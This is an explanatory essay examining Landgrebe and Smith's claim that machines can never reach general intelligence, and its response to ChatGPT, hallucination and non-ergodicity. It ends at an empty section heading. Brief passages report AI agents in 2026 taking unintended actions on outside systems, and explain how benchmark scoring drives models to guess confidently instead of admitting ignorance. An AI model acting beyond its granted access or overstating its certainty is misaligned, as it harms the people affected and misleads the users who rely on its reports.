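# Barry Smith's response to ChatGPT and large language models

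## The claim that machines cannot reach general intelligence, before and after ChatGPT

In August 2022 the philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith 2022). They argue that it is mathematically impossible for a computer to match or overtake the human mind, so no amount of time or computing power will produce one that does. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November of the same year, reviving the public debate about how close general machine intelligence might be. Smith and Landgrebe have since maintained, in essays, talks, a second edition of the book and a paper of October 2026, that their original argument also applies to ChatGPT and its successors.

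Smith teaches at the University at Buffalo and works on ontologies in the data science sense. An ontology is a shared, formally defined list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, which lets separate databases work together. He leads the development of Basic Formal Ontology, a very general ontology used by more than 600 ontology projects, according to his IAI author profile, *Barry Smith*. Landgrebe holds doctorates in medicine and biochemistry and founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims and medical billing since 2013.

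Landgrebe and Smith use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a machine whose intelligence at least equals a human's, or one that copes with the world's problems about as well as humans do. They contrast it with narrow AI, which works only within a domain that its design or training data fixed in advance. They do not object to narrow AI, which Landgrebe works on for a living. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) counts chess, Go and even producing and interpreting language among the tasks where narrow AI has already shown the capacity people were looking for.

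### The argument of 2022

An earlier version turned on conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned that a machine with AGI would have to hold a dialogue the way people do, that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, and that no program can therefore do the job. The book widened the target from dialogue to the whole apparatus behind it, the brain and central nervous system, which the authors call the human neurocognitive system. The argument then runs:

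1. AGI needs a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, meaning a program that reproduces its behaviour.
2. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to emulate it.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Where no adequate model exists, the computer has nothing to run, however fast its hardware is.

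Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, distinct from "complicated". A jet engine is complicated, but engineers have equations that predict what it will do, and Landgrebe and Smith call anything of that kind a logic system. They say every machine is a logic system, including a computer running a neural network with billions of parameters. Smith's examples of logic systems are the solar system, a phone, a car and the Chernobyl power station in normal running. His examples of complex systems include every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange, the earth's climate, and Chernobyl from the power surge of 26 April 1986 onwards. The same plant changed category within moments, because whether a system is complex depends on how it is behaving at the time, and something people built can behave that way too.

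Seven properties mark complex systems. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the first edition for the journal *Dialectica*, goes through them one by one:

- **Evolutionary character.** Elements come and go, the system's boundaries shift, and new types of element can appear.
- **Element-dependent interactions.** What happens depends on which kinds of element meet, as with the different proteins in a cell. For Newton's planets, mass and velocity are enough.
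- **Force overlay.** Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- **Non-ergodicity.** The average along one history over time differs from the average over many parallel histories, or does not exist.
- **Drivenness.** A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- **Context dependence.** The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, and so does the range of states the system can occupy.
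- **Chaos.** Small differences at the start can grow into large ones later.

A logic system has none of the seven properties. The solar system is only approximately a logic system, because astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but the planets' orbits are chaotic over tens of millions of years. The border between the two kinds of system therefore depends partly on how far ahead one wants to predict, which fits what the authors say about weather forecasts. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist and are useful, but deny that anyone can have a model that is both "synoptic" (it covers the system's behaviour as a whole) and "adequate" (it predicts accurately enough for the task).

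Landgrebe and Smith have become firmer in this claim over the years. In 2019 they wrote that modelling dialogue was out of reach of current mathematics, but left open that someone might one day propose a new type of model. In a 2022 University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*, Smith said such a model would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and added: "We are not holding our breath." By October 2026 they had nearly ruled it out. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) do not believe the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, even with the help of machine learning.

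The claim about models rests on Landgrebe and Smith's broader reading of thermodynamics and on what mathematicians have managed so far, so it is not a theorem. The press release likens AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but a perpetual motion machine would break a specific and very well tested law of physics. Smith's Buffalo colleague William Rapaport makes roughly this complaint in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), replying that they have shown AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. He also takes them to demand a perfect emulation. That reading seems too strong, since an adequate model need only be good enough for its purpose. Simon, too, grants that good approximations are hard to find but doubts that they are unavailable in principle. He cites NASA's recent asteroid missions as cases where engineers who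 wanted an accurate enough approximation found one. Those are not his best examples, because Landgrebe and Smith would class orbital mechanics among logic systems.

The opening premise looks weaker. A machine that coped with the world about as well as people do would satisfy Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI, and nothing in that definition requires it to work like a brain. Simon argues that a forecaster who cannot predict where a particular hurricane will make landfall can still build a model that behaves like hurricanes in general, and that an engineer might similarly build something with human-level intelligence without copying anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also have a second argument, which does not depend on the brain. They argue that the world is full of complex systems, and that a machine could deal with markets, conversations or small children only by predicting them, which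 would again require models that nobody can build. Simon doubts that people cope with such systems well enough to justify holding machines to that standard.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, in effect a very long equation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Through repeated adjustments, the model learns many regularities of spelling, grammar, style and subject matter. To write, the program runs the user's words through the equation, picks one of the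 probable next tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. The transformer, a network design from 2017, lets the model take account of tokens far back in the passage. Chatbot makers train the model further by having people or other programs score its answers and adjusting the parameters to favour answers that score well.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, describe the first of these stages but not the scoring. They regard the trained model as an approximate statistical description of its training texts. It does well on questions that resemble those texts. Where the texts contain little relevant information, it tends to hallucinate, presenting falsehoods as fact, such as wrong birth dates, nonexistent journal articles and invented Swiss valleys. They classify the model as a logic system and conclude that it can only partly emulate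 a human mind, just as a forecast only partly emulates the weather.

### From the first edition to the paper of 2026

Smith and his publisher have both dated the first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* too close to the release of ChatGPT. The book appeared on 12 August 2022, 110 days before the chatbot. Smith's 2024 essay puts both in November 2022. The publisher's description of the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), has the first edition appearing "the same week" as ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith's web page for the book repeats the phrase, above a list of interviews about the book that begins in August 2022. The copyright page may have contributed to the confusion, since it gives the year as 2023, and library catalogues therefore list the first edition as Landgrebe and Smith (2023). Hastings (2024), in *In Our Own Image*, has the order right. The error doesn't affect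 the book's argument, because on any of these dates Landgrebe and Smith had finished writing before the public saw ChatGPT.

They first responded within months, presenting the thesis at a seminar in Lugano in March 2023. According to the host university's report, USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they applied it to ChatGPT. Smith explained that a training set must vary as much as the data the system will later process, and that nobody can assemble such a set for human language. The theory also accounts, according to the report, for ChatGPT's weakness in "extreme" settings such as scientific or philosophical language, though this example is less convincing now. In July 2023 the pair answered Anders Søgaard, who had argued that language models can understand. Smith also wrote two essays for conferences in Budapest, one in 2023 on why ChatGPT is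 not intelligent and one in November 2024 on practical knowledge.

Janna Hastings edited a 2024 symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. The issue has more than eighteen contributors, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*, and the critics among them include Rapaport and Simon. The book's second edition came out on 30 April 2025, and the paper that restates the whole case is dated 9 October 2026.

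Routledge asked for a new edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in April 2024. The new edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the core argument, which still rests on two claims: human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, and nobody can model such systems in a way that would let them run inside a computer. The book grew from 342 pages to 434 and from thirteen chapters to fourteen. The added chapter, on the status of physics, comes before the two on complex systems and their models. It addresses the common objection that because the brain is a physical system and physics is computable, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that physics supplies only very incomplete models of nature, most of them for artificial or highly idealised settings.

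Other additions cover practical intelligence, the know-how that people have but cannot state as rules, and the idea that we live in a simulation. The authors also propose renaming "AI ethics" as the ethics of human uses of AI, because they think a machine has no will of its own to which ethics could apply. They also respond to people who think AGI has arrived or soon will, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

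### What the authors claim about language models

They claim that ChatGPT is a new instance of something they had already dealt with, though they do not say they foresaw it. Their earlier work supports this. The 2019 paper discusses GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and notes that it answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in a question-answering test. The 2022 book has a section on GPT and similar models in its chapter on why machines will not master human language. In the August 2022 press release, Smith conceded that GPT-3 gave convincing results in many fields, but thought its embarrassing errors made even the good answers look like "clever parlor tricks".

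When Smith wrote in 2024 that "nothing has changed in our arguments", he was referring to the reasoning, which includes no premise about how well any model performs. LLMs had improved a great deal between GPT-2 and the chatbots of 2024, but Landgrebe and Smith regard this as progress in modelling the regular part of language. Their 2026 paper describes LLMs as partial, perfectly computable models of a complex system that are good at "mostly correct syntax". On this view, a better LLM is still a partial model, and no series of partial models adds up to a model of the whole system.

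In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith deny that the failures of language models prove their thesis. They spend several pages on faults in the benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers measure their models, and then write that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis". Their thesis covers every machine that anyone could ever build, whereas a fault in a benchmark concerns one test at one time. They are less cautious a page later, when they predict that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will give believers in AGI evidence that machines will not become intelligent. This forecast about future models, unlike the impossibility claim, could be proved false within a few years.

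## Why Smith says ChatGPT neither understands nor is general

In *ChatGPT: Not Intelligent* (2023), Smith describes how ChatGPT answers a question. The software encodes the user's prompt as binary numbers, and a function fixed during training returns a likely continuation. Smith argues that ChatGPT's correct answers do not come from knowing that they are true. The same calculation produces false answers, so the program is working normally when it invents a fact.

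Smith also thinks ChatGPT's answers relate only to "a certain abstract simulacrum of a world", which its large but finite training set specifies exactly, much as software specifies the world of a video game. For the ChatGPT of 2023, this was roughly the internet as of September 2021. Landgrebe and Smith added in 2024 that the people and things in ChatGPT's answers resemble characters in a novel, who have only the features the author's sentences give them. ChatGPT's characters can also have contradictory features.

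Smith tested ChatGPT on the name of a colleague, Kristóf Nyíri, a Hungarian philosopher who has also published as J. C. Nyíri and who co-edited the volume in which the essay appeared. In a conversation that Smith put online, ChatGPT described three philosophers with similar names: a Jozef who died in 2018, his son Janos, known for work in logic and the philosophy of language, and a J. Christoph, an emeritus professor in Paris and an expert on "heritagization". Smith found that ChatGPT did very well on J. K. Rowling. He attributes the difference to the internet being full of text about Harry Potter and having far less in or about Hungarian.

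Smith gets some technical details wrong. He gives the function "some 1.5 billion parameters", which was the size of GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later, and OpenAI has not published a figure for the first ChatGPT. He also calls the function a very long polynomial, but polynomials use only addition and multiplication, and a transformer also needs exponentials and division. Neither error affects his argument, which requires only a fixed function that a computer can calculate. His more serious mistake is to say that the function's mathematical abilities must be very simple because a Turing machine can run it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each step is simple, but a programmer could break any program into such steps, including one that forecasts the weather or checks proofs.

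The comparison with a video game no longer fits well. Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 search the web, run programs and read long documents that a user has just uploaded. Their parameters stay the same, but the text that goes into the function may be minutes old, so they can answer questions about events after their training ended. A fixed function also need not have a fixed subject matter, just as a pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, although its circuits never change. Part of Smith's point still holds, because training also fixed how the model handles new text, and this may work badly when that text differs enough from the training text. Smith expected this limit to outlast hallucination, writing that even a GPT that invented nothing would still answer in relation to an unchanging world.

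### Narrow or general

Smith admits that ChatGPT seems general, since it responds in its way to prompts on every subject, but he classes it as narrow. He compares it to Google Translate, which covers many languages and topics but works only within the world that its training data define. He thinks the same is true of ChatGPT. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith said more directly that general AI must respond to novel situations, whereas ChatGPT can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material.

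In a footnote, Smith's essay cites the opposing case, made in October 2023 by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They call a system narrow if it performs one task, or a predetermined set of tasks, for which its makers trained it, and they count the old translation program SYSTRAN as narrow. They call the models behind ChatGPT general because a user can describe a task in the prompt that the designers never thought of. One of their examples defines "equiantonyms" as words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, and asks for some. "Give" and "take" would be a correct answer. A translation program could only translate the request, so Smith's comparison misses the feature that matters most to his opponents.

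Smith could reply that the task merely recombines opposites and letter counts, which are both common in the training text. That reply depends on how new a situation has to be. Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an intelligent animal deals suddenly, without trial and error, with a situation that is new to both it and its species. Most people rarely do this, so the definition is demanding for humans too.

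Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim less than their title suggests. They mean tasks that people can pose and answer in words, with measurable results. This excludes looking after small children in a playground, one of Landgrebe and Smith's regular examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also allow an AGI to have many flaws, while Landgrebe and Smith require it to match human beings. The ChatGPT of 2023 was not an AGI in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, but "narrow" describes it poorly.

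The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think passing a good enough test is sufficient, however the system works inside. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar case in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that how a system produces its answers also matters, since a large enough table could list a good reply to every possible input and nobody would call the table intelligent.

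Smith, like Maudlin, treats the fact that ChatGPT predicts likely text as a reason to deny that it understands anything. Agüera y Arcas draws the opposite conclusion. According to a summary by MIT's Poggio Lab, his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting, and that language models therefore have real intelligence. Smith's description of how ChatGPT works cannot decide between these views, because both men accept it and because a cell-by-cell description of a brain would not mention knowledge either.

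Whether ChatGPT understands may also matter less than Smith supposes. Landgrebe said on a podcast that LLMs sound intelligent without grasping meaning in open contexts. According to the *Show Notes for Episode 3*, the host answered that aeroplanes do not fly like birds but still outperform them. Likewise, a machine without understanding in Smith's sense might do most of what people use understanding for.

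### Counting conversations

Robert West of University College London contributed *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable* (West 2024) to the 2024 symposium on the book. He proposed a version of AGI that depends only on output. A system qualifies if, over a wide range of tasks, its output meets the standards by which we call people intelligent. He thought machines might reach something like this within a few years, but accepted that it would not satisfy Landgrebe and Smith.

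They replied that a chatbot cannot even take part in a conversation. It reacts to what the user types, but cannot keep up an exchange that meets people's more demanding psychological needs. They argued that nobody can obtain the material to train a model for conversation, because there are too many possible conversations. Each utterance and response depends on the others, and after very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in our galaxy. After a few more, there are more than stars in the universe.

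The count itself is right. If each turn allows 1,000 sensible replies, four turns give 1,000⁴, or 10¹², possible dialogues, which is more than the few hundred billion stars in the galaxy. Eight turns give 10²⁴, which is at the top of the usual estimates for the number of stars in the observable universe. A training set of ten trillion tokens, divided into dialogues of 200 tokens each, would contain 5 × 10¹⁰ dialogues, or about one for every twenty trillion possible eight-turn dialogues.

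But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner doesn't need to have seen every case. There are roughly 10²⁰ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, and a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add any of them. People also learn to converse after hearing at most a tiny fraction of those 10²⁴ dialogues, since someone aged thirty has lived for only about a billion seconds. If the number of possible dialogues ruled out learning from examples, people couldn't learn to converse that way either.

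Landgrebe and Smith's own examples raise the same problem. They accept that machines play Go better than humans, even though Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than any program could examine. They could answer that Go has fixed rules, so a program can produce endless practice games by playing against itself, whereas nobody can write a program that produces endless realistic human partners. That is a better argument, but it depends on whether conversation has regularities that a model can learn, not on the number of possible conversations.

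ChatGPT cannot be Maudlin's table, because no computer could store a reply for each of 10²⁴ dialogues. A chatbot that replies sensibly to a new dialogue must therefore use a more compact method. This argument does not settle whether that method counts as understanding.

### Why models hallucinate

On 19 November 2025 Landgrebe gave a lecture called "Why machines will never stop hallucinating" in Smith's University at Buffalo course, *Ontology and AI*. According to the abstract on the course schedule, the lecture would use two theorems to show that nobody can ensure that an LLM does not hallucinate. Rice's theorem rules out a program that could correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never printing a falsehood. Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer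 could list, has statements it can neither prove nor refute.

Neither theorem forces a language model to state falsehoods. Rice's theorem shows that no single method of checking works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one, such as that a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. On Gödel's theorem, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can respond to an undecidable question by saying that it is undecidable.

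Landgrebe's reading list includes a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues with a result closer to what he needs. Suzuki and colleagues prove a general version of it. Every language model is a computer program, so one can list all possible models and then define a set of correct answers that disagrees with the first model on one question, with the second on another, and so on, returning to each model infinitely many times. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions by the standard of these answers, whatever its design or training.

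This shows that errors will never fall to zero, but they could still become rare. Even if a model fails on infinitely many questions, people may hardly ever ask them, just as they hardly ever ask questions longer than a million words. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Landgrebe and Smith would say that nobody can collect such data for human language, and the proof does not show that anyone can. But that objection is about data and does not depend on the results of Rice and Gödel. Landgrebe's abstract also states that hallucinations prevent the use of LLMs for automating tasks. To support this, he would have to show that hallucinations are frequent, since employers already automate tasks with machines that sometimes fail.

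*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains the frequency of these errors by ordinary statistics. It argues that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model's own probabilities are used to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, the share of errors in what the model writes will be at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular one cannot tell the right date from the 364 or so wrong ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished its first stage of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

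This supports Smith's explanation of the Nyíri case. Facts about Rowling appear in the training text thousands of times, while facts about Nyíri seldom appear. Smith also wrote that ChatGPT seemed "statistically primed" to avoid saying "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues give a reason. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers could change this by deducting a point for each wrong answer. Guessing would then raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

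They had not solved the problem by November 2026. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers were unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so a confident tone was only slight evidence of accuracy. The models attempted 471 answers to questions that left out whom or what they were about, and only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. These rates apply to the study's questions, not to everyday use.

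Models have some information about their own reliability. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the confidence of larger models matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This is weak evidence against the claim that ChatGPT knows nothing, at least if knowing includes being able to tell a likely answer from a guess, which Smith would probably deny.

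### Machines without a will

Smith has a separate argument for the claim in the book's title that does not depend on how capable machines become. He writes in his course schedule that computers "cannot have a will, because computers don't give a damn". Without a will, he reasons, a machine cannot seek power, so machines will not take over from people.

Landgrebe and Smith used this argument against Simon (2024), who had written in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that even if there are limits to how well a computer can cope with its surroundings, some machines might still outperform us at many tasks that help in gaining power, just as we outperform chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith answered that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers can never have. This misses Simon's point, which was about what machines could do, not what they might want.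 A chess program, for example, can capture its opponent's queen without any desire, in Smith's sense, to win.

People can also supply the goal. West describes AI agents that have "something akin to a 'purpose'", a standing instruction to maximise some quantity by whatever means the program selects. In 2026 developers and testers reported several cases of AI agents taking unintended actions on outside computer systems. An agent needs a task and access to cause that kind of harm, whether or not it has a will. Simon's review of the book ends with the words "I am still afraid", although Simon agrees with Landgrebe and Smith about the limits of current AI.

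The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible and does not dispute that machines lack a will. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024), he asks instead whether ruling the world requires general intelligence, and mentions surveillance, propaganda and the loss of human skills. One of his examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in 1995. Its GPS antenna failed, the crew kept trusting the automatic navigation for thirty hours, and the ship ran onto a sandbank.

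Fjelland says that his title is not meant literally, so he has not refuted Landgrebe and Smith's title. He objects mainly to their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and recommends removing it along with the last page of the book. In reply, they conceded that drivers are losing the ability to read maps and that technology can make its users more stupid in some respects. They said their book is about whether anyone can create intelligence, not about the value of technology. This describes most of the book fairly, but it does not defend the subtitle.

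### The uses Smith accepts

Smith's course begins with a week on "The Glory and the Misery of Large Language Models", which includes material on teaching yourself history with ChatGPT. Under the spring 2026 rules on the University at Buffalo's course page, students must write a first draft without an LLM. They may then either declare that they used no AI or ask an LLM to help improve the draft. Those who use an LLM must hand in a log of the whole exchange, and Smith grades the originality of the draft, the creativity of the prompts and the quality of the final essay. He warns students that LLMs often invent references.

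In mid-2026 Smith discussed language models in a joint interview with his Buffalo colleague John Beverley, published by Charlie (2026) as *Commercializing Ontology*. Smith said that statistical systems can generate useful outputs but do not by themselves explain what kinds of things exist in a field, how they are related or which inferences are justified. For that, he said, "one needs an explicit semantic framework", meaning an ontology. Beverley answered the question about using AI tools at work: "We use them, and it would be silly not to." He listed drafting code, suggesting terms and writing first versions of definitions as uses, but added that a polished definition can still be wrong, for example by confusing a process with its result.

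An ontology can help catch mistakes of that sort because it specifies which kinds of thing exclude each other, and a program can check a model's output against it. It helps less with the errors that Kalai and colleagues describe. A wrong birthday is still a date, so it passes the check unless somebody has also stored the right one.

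## The argument that training data cannot capture intelligent behaviour

Landgrebe and Smith think that no record of past behaviour, however large, is a good enough sample of what intelligent people will do next. In their October 2026 paper, they put this in mathematical form by combining ergodicity, an idea from statistical physics, with the standard theory of machine learning.

### Ergodicity and prediction

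If a thousand people each toss a fair coin once, about half the tosses come up heads. If one person tosses a fair coin a thousand times, about half come up heads too. The average over many parallel histories is the ensemble average, and the average along one history is the time average. A process is ergodic if the two agree in the long run:

lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

X(t) is the value of the measured quantity at time t. The left side is the average of those values along a single history up to time T, as T grows without limit. E[X] is the ensemble average. If the two sides differ, or the left side does not converge, the process is non-ergodic with respect to X.

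This matters for learning because one long record of a process reveals its averages if the process is ergodic, but may mislead if it isn't. Landgrebe and Smith's example of an ergodic process is a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium, where over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. They say the motion becomes non-ergodic if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still be predictable. A savings account that pays a fixed 2 per cent a year is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, because its running average rises for ever, yet the bank can calculate the balance decades ahead. Ergodic processes can also be unpredictable, as with tosses of a fair coin, where nobody can predict the next result. Showing that a process is impossible to model therefore takes more than showing that it is non-ergodic.

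### The Peters gamble

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, a single player gets about as many heads as tails and so loses about 5 per cent a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

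After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The typical player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. A few very lucky players pull up the mean. About 14 per cent of players finish with more than they started with, and only about one in a hundred finishes above the mean.

The gamble is non-ergodic in wealth, but the paragraphs above contain a complete model of it. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, show that the change in the logarithm of wealth per round is ergodic, meaning that its average over time is the same as its average over the crowd. That average, (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 ≈ −0.053, gives the typical player's loss directly. Peters and Gell-Mann use this result to correct a decision theory textbook that recommends repeating any game with a favourable expected value. Peters and Adamou (2018), in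 *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call a change of scale like the one from wealth to its logarithm an "ergodicity transformation" and work out which kinds of wealth process have one.

A player who understands the gamble can profit from it. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, so the typical player gains about 0.6 per cent a round. Non-ergodicity makes the crowd's average a bad guide for the individual, but the individual can still find a better one.

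Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection. They answer that the example is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack regularity, by which they mean recurrent patterns. That may be true, and Peters and Adamou do not show that every process has an ergodicity transformation. But if the gamble can be modelled because it has regularities, and real complex systems cannot because they have too few, then the argument now depends on the lack of regularity rather than on non-ergodicity.

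### From past data to new cases

Training a model means reducing its errors on examples. Landgrebe and Smith write the average error on those examples, called the empirical risk, as:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and n is the number of examples. Each example i consists of an input xᵢ and the correct output yᵢ. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ, and Σᵢ sums the losses over all examples. When a language model trains on text, x is a passage and y is the token that follows it.

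Users care about the average error over all the cases that might come up, called the true risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

D is a probability distribution, which specifies how often each pair of input and output occurs, and E is the average over it. If the training examples are a random sample from the same D that the model meets in use, statisticians can prove, under certain conditions, that the empirical risk will be close to the true risk. Landgrebe and Smith call the training distribution D₀ and the distribution in use D₁. They say the guarantee fails when:

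D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀

The symbol ∪ joins two sets. Read this way, the formula means that some cases in use lie outside what the training distribution covers. The sentence introducing it requires only that the two distributions differ, which is a much weaker condition. For example, if flu makes up 40 per cent of a clinic's cases in January and 5 per cent in July, the distribution has shifted even though no new disease has appeared. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the formula is always true of human intelligence and its surroundings, so nobody can ever collect an adequate sample.

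Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low training error then guarantees nothing about later performance. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a model will fail. Newton tested his law of gravity on the planets, moons and comets that astronomers knew in the 1680s, and engineers now use it to steer spacecraft. Landgrebe and Smith would reply, fairly, that orbits are close to being a logic system, but they would then be conceding that performance outside the training data depends on whether the old regularities still hold there.

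Experiments also count against inferring directly that a process is unlearnable because it is non-ergodic. A bag might hold two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over many draws is 50 per cent heads, but in any one history it is 90 or 10 per cent. It is also easy to learn, since after three heads in a row the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

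Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on artificial sources of this general kind, with separate parts that never mix. They calculated in advance the lowest error any predictor could reach at each position in a sequence, and the networks' errors approached that limit during training. As an illustration, they describe a source that produces text about either Harry Potter or Willy Wonka, and the network uses the earlier words to work out which. Riechers and colleagues tested only sequences from the sources used in training, and they leave open how well networks handle other sequences. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the real world keeps producing new sources that were not in the training data.

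They therefore need a further premise that ergodicity does not supply, namely that situations calling for intelligence are new in ways that no learnable regularity in past data covers. They came close to stating it in 2024, when they wrote that mathematics can describe only regularities. Yet they also accept that language models capture the regular part of language, so the dispute is about how much of intelligent behaviour is regular in this sense. A doctor who sees a combination of symptoms nobody has described before still relies on what she knows about organs, infections and drugs. How far such knowledge applies to new situations probably varies by task, and the mathematics in the 2026 paper does not measure it.

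Human beings pose a difficulty for this premise. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. A person facing a new situation has not prepared for that situation, but does have a childhood of learning and a very long evolutionary history behind them. As with conversation, a finite amount of past experience is evidently enough for humans. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that brains do not run mathematical models, but they would then be assuming that no algorithm could do with past experience what a brain does, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

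### Neural networks as universal approximators

Supporters of neural networks often appeal to a theorem that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. According to the theorem, networks with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function throughout a closed and bounded range of inputs, to within any margin of error above zero. The supporters argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can produce it.

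Landgrebe and Smith point out three restrictions:

- The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find it.
- It covers fixed functions on a bounded range, whereas complex systems have open and shifting ranges.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which non-ergodicity puts in doubt.

The point about training is correct and important, since knowing that good parameters exist does not help anyone find them. The point about range has less force against language models. A model takes a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though astronomically large. As for stability, the right answer to "Who won yesterday?" changes every day, but it changes much less if the input also includes the date and the sports news. Some questions will still depend on facts missing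 from the input, but people who lack those facts cannot answer them either.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon complained that Landgrebe and Smith sometimes treated the theorem as a limitation, as if it showed that networks can only fit curves, whereas he considers it a remarkable achievement. By 2026 they disagreed less, because Landgrebe and Smith had come to accept that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. They and Simon still disagree about whether training can find the right function, and the theorem supports neither side on that question.

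### Simulating the brain from physics

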